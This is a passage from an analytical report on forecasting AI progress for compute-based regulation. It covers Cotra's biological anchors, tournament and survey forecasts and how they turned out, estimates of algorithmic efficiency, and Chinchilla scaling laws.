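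*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which uses much of Cotra's data, assumes a budget of $1 billion to $100 billion and that a dollar will eventually buy 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP, which gives future training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. This range is six orders of magnitude wide because it multiplies the two low ends together and the two high ends together. If the errors were independent and the two ranges had the same confidence level, the combined interval would be only about 4.5 orders of magnitude wide. Using the extremes is a sensible precaution when the factors might be correlated. But the estimate also assumes no significant improvement in methods for 20 to 50 years, though it acknowledges that such improvements could greatly reduce the compute needed. Its range therefore still leaves out the factor that caused most of Cotra's error.

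The compute requirement remains mostly untested. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2026 methods. Nesov's revised estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4.x is about five times that, and no model has yet brought 30% economic growth. If his estimate is roughly right, the lifetime median was too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave that anchor a weight of 5%. The other five anchors' medians are at least a thousand times higher, so they remain untested.

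Alexander thinks the short horizon is ruled out too, because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and increasingly do tasks that take hours. But the length of task a model can complete is different from the length of example it needs in training. Pretraining has a very short horizon, since the model predicts one token at a time, yet some language models can now complete tasks that take people several hours. Later training on longer tasks makes this evidence less clear, but if anything it suggests that models can learn more from short examples than Cotra expected.

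The choice between these anchors affects forecast dates less when progress is faster. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about 19 years of growth at Cotra's rates but only about 7 at the later ones. Faster progress does not help a government set a threshold in FLOP, because the two medians still differ by a factor of ten million.

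## Direct forecasts by experts and superforecasters about AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked participants directly about some of the quantities in Cotra's 2020 model. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

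*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could reason however they liked but submitted only the final quantity, so their forecasts count as unusually careful direct guesses.

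### Chip prices and training costs

For each numerical question, participants gave a median and four other percentiles, including the 5th and 95th, which bound a 90% interval. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar, compares the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's inputs and Epoch AI's later estimates. The group's interval runs from the median of its members' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, so it is roughly the range a typical participant would have given and leaves out much of the disagreement between participants.

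| | Cotra | Tournament median | Tournament 90% interval | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (for 2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (for 2024) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (2023) |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (for 2025) | $35 million (for 2024) | $10 million to $70 million | $50 million (2022) |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 | – |
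| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 | – |

The tournament's median forecast for operations per dollar was too low by a factor of six, and the true figure passed the top of the interval before the forecast date. Cotra's original figure was too low by a factor of ten. Her revision, made while the tournament was running, came within about 10% of Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, although it was probably still too low for 2025. The tournament question used retail prices, while Cotra's revision allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two to three. This difference explains about half of the gap between her revised figure and the tournament's.

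Cotra's revision shows decomposition working as its defenders hope, since it can be traced to three inputs. Her first estimate was based on an ageing chip, whose replacement did two to three times as much computation per dollar. It also used the ordinary rental price, without the discounts, and assumed that training runs achieved a third of a chip's peak speed, a share that had since risen to about half. With the middle of each range, the corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4, which is almost exactly the size of the revision.

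The tournament's error was harder to repair because the starting figure was wrong. Many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question referred to, and one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. As a result, some predicted that computing would cost more in 2024 than it already did in 2022. The upper half of the interval would have had to be 2.4 times as wide in orders of magnitude to include the 2023 figure, but looking up the current price would have been a better remedy.

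The tournament's median forecast for the cost of the largest training run was probably too low, and Cotra's forecast was probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which was already above the tournament's median for 2024 two years early. If spending then grew 1.7-fold a year, the rate in Alexander's review of Cotra's model, the largest run would have cost about $145 million in 2024 and $250 million in 2025. The tournament's median would then be about four times too low, and Cotra's forecast for 2025 about four times too high. Even for 2030, the superforecasters' median was only about $100 million.

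Alexander's finding that all of Cotra's growth rates were too low needs qualifying for spending. The 1.4-fold yearly growth he attributes to her matches the doubling every two years that she assumed from 2025 onwards, but before 2025 she expected spending to double about every six months.

Participants who forecast low costs usually multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Some argued that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Those who forecast high costs worked from what companies could afford. The experts' initial forecasts were well above the superforecasters', but the experts lowered theirs after the discussions, which made them less accurate. Discussion had less effect on views about long-run threats, the tournament's main subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts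 of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months.

All this is a single comparison, and only two of its inputs can be checked even roughly. Just 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, along with five or six AI specialists, who were too few for Hadshar to analyse separately.

### Two answers from the same people

The tournament also lets us compare the superforecasters' direct forecast with a partly decomposed one. Hadshar put their medians into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement, which moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When a survey at the end of the tournament asked the superforecasters for this probability directly, they gave 3.75%, about a ninth of the model's figure.

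Some of that gap reflects real disagreement. The superforecasters never forecast the compute requirement, and their comments suggest that they would have rejected much of Cotra's model. But their direct answers were also inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as world economic growth above 15% in a year, and the median superforecaster gave that a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. Since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, the probability for 2100 can't be lower. Respondents probably answered each question without checking it against their answer to the other.

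### The tournament's AI forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
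| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But faster progress in language models raises all four scores together, so the errors in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier forecasting contests, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 and 2022, in which forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

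However, forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. The tournament's median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes a year from superforecasters and 0.6 million from experts. The true figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 1.5 to 1.8 orders of magnitude too high. By contrast, Meng and colleagues found that experts' energy forecasts had been too pessimistic. A government that shifted every technology forecast towards faster progress would therefore make some of them worse.

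### When models would match a team of virologists

None of those questions concerned a dangerous capability. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about what has gone wrong in complex laboratory procedures.

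Most participants expected models to reach this level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* adds that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The condition for the 1.5% estimate had therefore already been met when the study was published in July 2025.

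A typical participant was wrong by more than five years, but we can't infer from that how many participants' intervals missed the actual date. Someone with a median of 2032 could still have given 2025 a 5% chance. The test also measures only part of what an attacker would need, so a participant who was wrong about the test might still be right to doubt that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

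Much of the error was about what models could already do, which the institute says the experts underestimated. Running the test on the newest model settled the question. Such an error could matter a lot when setting a compute threshold. An official who trusted the experts' dates would have concluded that the training runs of early 2025 were too small to produce this capability.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

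Direct forecasts have done much better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Participants could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and about a third of them gave a valid one.

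| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
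| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks combined, the 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time. Including the last two questions lowers the figure to about 78%. These intervals were far better calibrated than the 90% intervals in psychologists' studies, which usually contain the correct value only 30% to 60% of the time.

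These results still cover only seven outcomes, and as in the temperature experiments, most of the intervals for one question could contain the result or miss it together. Benchmark scores given as percentages also can't go above 100, which limits how far a forecast can miss. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its review, so some of the intervals it counted as hits may not contain the final score.

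Even the near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 12 times the previous best. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Individual answers also varied widely, though using the median limited the effect of extreme ones. Some people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible, and a few thought that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, at least eight times the true share.

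Participants underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given about $19 billion.

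Forecasts about danger were less accurate than those about benchmarks. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was only 30%, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many participants had argued that models would struggle to devise new kinds of threat. The higher rating also applied if a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and they did not expect that to happen so soon. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve.)

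### The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026

Some forecasts change greatly before anyone can score them. The AI Futures Project combines mathematical models with its members' own judgement, so its dates are only partly direct guesses. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in the year they considered most likely for superhuman AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates but wrote that better models and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident".

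Less than three months later, they made a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

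Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

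A new forecast date does not show that the old interval was too narrow, because someone who gives even odds of an event before 2029 already considers 2027 quite possible. The AI researcher does not exist yet, so no interval for its date has been proved right or wrong.

The 4% forecast is better evidence of overconfidence. Suppose the model's forecast of the speed-up followed a bell curve. A value with a 4% chance of being exceeded is 1.75 standard deviations above the middle. If the curve should have been twice as wide, the same value would be only 0.875 standard deviations above the middle and have a 19% chance of being exceeded. The surprise is therefore almost five times as likely if the forecast was half as wide as it should have been as it is if the width was right. If those two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the forecast was too narrow rises to about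 83%.

That figure is probably too high, because METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The model also predicts many quantities, and the project published an early revision because one of those predictions looked badly wrong. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who makes enough predictions should see a few events happen that they gave only a 4% chance.

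The new forecasts could also be overconfident. The project's methods give median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several depend on the same report from METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

### When to rely on a direct forecast

The most accurate of these forecasts were made one year ahead, for benchmarks with published scores and a visible trend. In such cases, forecasters may add little to extrapolating the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in its tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

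The worst forecasts were either based on mistaken beliefs about the present, as with chip prices and the virology test, or were about events several years away. An adviser can easily fix the first problem by checking current prices and testing the newest models before asking anyone for a forecast. Those tests also show whether any existing model is close enough to the capability to be a precedent for a direct guess. If no model is that close, these cases give little reason to trust a narrow interval from anyone.

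Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk by 2100. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

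## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

An estimate of the compute needed for a capability becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same result with less. Cotra underestimated the growth rate of training efficiency more than any other growth rate in her forecast of transformative AI. Later estimates for language models are higher but vary widely, from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

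### Measuring progress at a fixed level

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. This is roughly how much compute the reference year's methods would have needed for the same result. If methods have become six times as efficient in a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier year's terms.

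Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that efficiency on image recognition improved 1.7-fold a year, faster than the original rate of Moore's law. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a single task with an easy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that easy targets hide progress because even old designs reach them as compute budgets grow, so new designs seem to add little.

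The threefold figure for language models comes from Ho and others (2024), who analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold in pretraining. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is closer to 2.5-fold a year. But newer models had both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this could cut the total about tenfold, which would leave roughly twofold a year.

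### The sixfold estimate

To separate methods from compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models in the same family use the same methods and data, so Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, which gave an average of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for every other model, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

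These estimates all depend on k, which comes from only twelve models. The table shows the yearly gain that each family implies, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row gives the range across all three families instead of a 95% interval.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain among the most capable models | Gain among models with the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
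| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |
| Average | 0.168 | 6 (1 to 50) | 9 (3 to 40) |

In the last column, the interval from Llama 2 ends at 6 and the one from Llama 3.1 starts at 20, so at least one must be wrong. Each interval reflects how closely b follows a straight line over time but treats k, the main source of uncertainty, as known. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. An adviser should use the range of 1 to 50, even though it spans 1.7 orders of magnitude for a single factor.

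### Catching up and the sixtyfold estimate

These estimates mostly concern progress at the frontier, which is how much new methods improve the best models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. A government needs the catch-up rate if it wants a compute threshold to keep covering models with a known dangerous capability.

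One analysis used models released between 2023 and 2025 to measure directly how fast the training compute needed for a given score falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a weighted average of 57-fold a year across scores, usually rounded to 60, and by a median of 16-fold. In a spot check, a small model from the Chinese developer Alibaba outperformed a larger one released seven and a half months earlier while using about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year.

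There are several reasons to doubt the sixtyfold figure:

- **The results are unstable.** Among the scores that counted towards the average, the rate ranged from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold a year.
- **Errors in compute estimates can set records.** A model whose compute is underestimated looks unusually efficient. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold, largely because of a couple of wrong figures.
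- **The first model to reach a score may be wasteful.** xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Nobody had improved methods that much in a week.
- **Newer models may be better at benchmarks than at real work.** Developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests, and the questions can leak into the training data.
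- **Some of the cost has moved.** Newer models often reason at length before answering, so they need less training compute but more compute in use.

Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which a critic suspected were driving the result, still left a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The other problems remain. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix but considered it unreliable. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

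The two sides were closer than the headline figure suggests. The analysis's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Both sides also forecast the least compute a model would need by September 2026 to match a Chinese model that had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. The analysis's author expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. Sixtyfold is best treated as a high scenario.

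### Why the rates differ

Part of the gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while the sixtyfold analysis included them. Including them makes sense for a capability that some available model already has, since other developers can copy it this way. But if no model has shown the capability, there is nothing to copy, and the catch-up rate would overstate how fast the compute needed for it falls.

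The reduction in compute also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removing modern improvements one at a time, and found that most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They estimated that all known improvements together would reduce it less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold estimated from historical models. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language model, with transformers. This reduced compute about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one, and by extrapolation about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. In their reconstruction, this switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains by 2023, on a log scale.

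In their experiments, multiplying the separate gains from each improvement predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold, but combining the improvements in one model gave only 7.9-fold. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying a longer list of them would make an estimate of algorithmic progress worse.

When new methods help mainly at large scale, the measured fall in required compute depends on the scale at which a developer tests them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. But if the company tests the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold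 gain. The second measurement is more relevant to a fixed capability, because developers reproduce that capability with smaller and smaller training runs. If methods help less at those scales, the decline in required compute should slow.

Results from small-scale tests are also hard to extrapolate to large models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. But small models have less spare capacity for poor text, so they benefit more from careful filtering than large ones. And many of the design changes were meant to stop very large training runs from failing.

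Measures of pretraining alone leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same error in predicting text, between 0.902 and 0.904, but according to 机器之心 they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. These gains also took compute, so not all of them count as algorithmic progress.

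Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If "dominated" means contributing more than half of the growth in effective compute, methods must have improved faster than training compute, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models. That fits the sixfold estimate better than the threefold one. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the company's training compute has grown more slowly than the industry's, even a threefold rate could be enough, so Kaplan's statement is consistent with either estimate.

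The rate may also be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined a measure of prediction error for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Bigger training runs also reduce it, so the acceleration can't all be credited to better methods, and 机器之心 reports that capability scores did not speed up as much. Still, a rate averaged over the past decade may be a poor guide to the next two years.

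### What the rate does to a forecast

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows what it would need later at three constant rates of progress.

| Yearly gain | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

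After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, despite the same starting point. At threefold a year, the capability would still need slightly more than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, while at sixfold it would need well under a third of it. At sixtyfold, it would need far less compute than was used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. That is hard to believe for a capability at today's frontier, which suggests that a rate measured partly over periods of less than a year shouldn't be extrapolated over two years.

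The interval has to widen as the forecast looks further ahead. Let x₀ be the compute needed today in orders of magnitude, so that 10²⁶ FLOP is 26, and let r be the number of orders of magnitude by which it falls each year. After t years, the requirement is:

x(t) = x₀ − r × t

Any error in r is multiplied by t. Its standard deviation is therefore multiplied by t as well, and its variance, which is the standard deviation squared, by t². If the errors in x₀ and r are independent, their variances add:

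variance(t) = variance(0) + t² × variance(rate)

The variance grows with t² because an error in the rate repeats every year. If the errors were independent from year to year, some would cancel and the variance would grow only in proportion to t.

Suppose the 90% interval for the compute required today extends a factor of 10, or 1 order of magnitude, either way, and the requirement falls sixfold a year, give or take a factor of 3. The interval for the rate then runs from 2-fold to 18-fold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude either way. If the errors are normally distributed, interval widths combine as standard deviations do, so after two years the interval for the requirement extends √(1² + (2 × 0.48)²), or about 1.4 orders of magnitude, either way.

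| Years ahead | Central estimate (FLOP) | 90% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | factor of 10 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | factor of 13 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | factor of 24 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | factor of about 390 |

For about the first 2.1 years, most of the forecast's uncertainty comes from uncertainty about today's compute requirement, so testing current models is the best way to narrow it. After that, uncertainty about how fast the requirement falls matters more, and the interval would stay wide even if today's requirement were known exactly. Using Ho and colleagues' full range of 1-fold to 50-fold for the rate would widen the two-year forecast from a factor of 24 either way to a factor of more than 90.

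The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, which is unlikely if the same outlook on AI shapes both estimates. If the errors tended to push the forecast the same way, with a correlation of 0.5, the two-year interval would extend by a factor of about 49 in either direction, twice the factor for independent errors.

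## Bounds on compute and data from scaling laws

To forecast how far algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed for a capability, forecasters need a starting estimate of that compute. If no model has shown the capability, they can make the estimate with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on.

### The Chinchilla law

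Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. For example, if α is 0.35, making the model ten times larger divides A/N^α by 2.2.

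Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model has to halve the text. The loss is lowest when a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the matching cut in text would cost:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two exponents are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the equation simplifies to:

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

Compute does not appear in this formula, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the ratio is 20 if α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

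At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. Therefore 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with √(10²⁶ ÷ 120), or about 0.9 trillion, parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea on a model far larger than any they had used for the fit. An existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%.

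The law replaced one from 2020, under which a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. A developer scaling up GPT-3 to 10²⁶ FLOP by the 2020 law would have planned for about 1.3 trillion tokens, a fourteenth of what the newer law gives. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier experiments' training settings, which made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was.

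The new law also had a fault. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula did not fit them. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and two other methods in the original Chinchilla paper supported that ratio. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the results too much. The corrected formula gives about 20.

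The early stop also made the intervals far too narrow. The original 80% interval for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval is about 50 times wider. They calculate that the original precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

The table shows what each version recommends for 10²⁶ FLOP.

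| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 20 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 20 |
| Published formula | 0.4 trillion | 39 trillion | 92 |
| Corrected formula | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 |

The choice of formula makes little difference to the loss. If the corrected formula is right, a developer who followed the published one would waste about a quarter of the compute. But the two formulas differ by a factor of 2.4 in how much text they require, so compute is a much better guide to a model's loss than to the amount of text used to train it.

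Developers often depart from the ratio on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheap to run. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines has 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 33 billion parameters on less than 0.7 trillion tokens.

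### From loss to text that passes for human

A loss figure does not tell anyone what a model can do. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to interpret it, which they and their colleagues at Epoch AI call the Direct Approach. It estimates how much of a model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it from a person's, and how much compute would make that text as long as a scientific paper. The steps are:

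1. Subtract E from the loss that the scaling law predicts. The remainder, the excess loss, measures how far the model's predictions are from real human writing, per token.
2. Calculate how much text an ideal judge needs. This judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. Every token shifts the odds a little, and the average shift, on a natural-log scale, equals the excess loss. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about ln 10 ÷ (L − E) tokens.
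3. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because human judges notice less than an ideal one.
4. Choose how long the text must pass for human. Barnett and Besiroglu use the length of a scientific paper as a guide, on the assumption that AI able to do science would transform the economy.
5. Run the scaling law backwards to find the compute that makes the excess loss small enough.

In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) gives an example that assumes a slowdown factor of 10. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies an excess loss of about 0.14. A human judge would then need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to recognise its writing as a machine's. A typical paper has 4,000 words, about 27 times as many. Under the published scaling law, excess loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.154, so doubling the length the judge needs takes about 100 times the compute. Raising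 it to the length of a paper takes 27^(1/0.154), or about 2 billion, times GPT-4's compute. That is 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which Liu estimates would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

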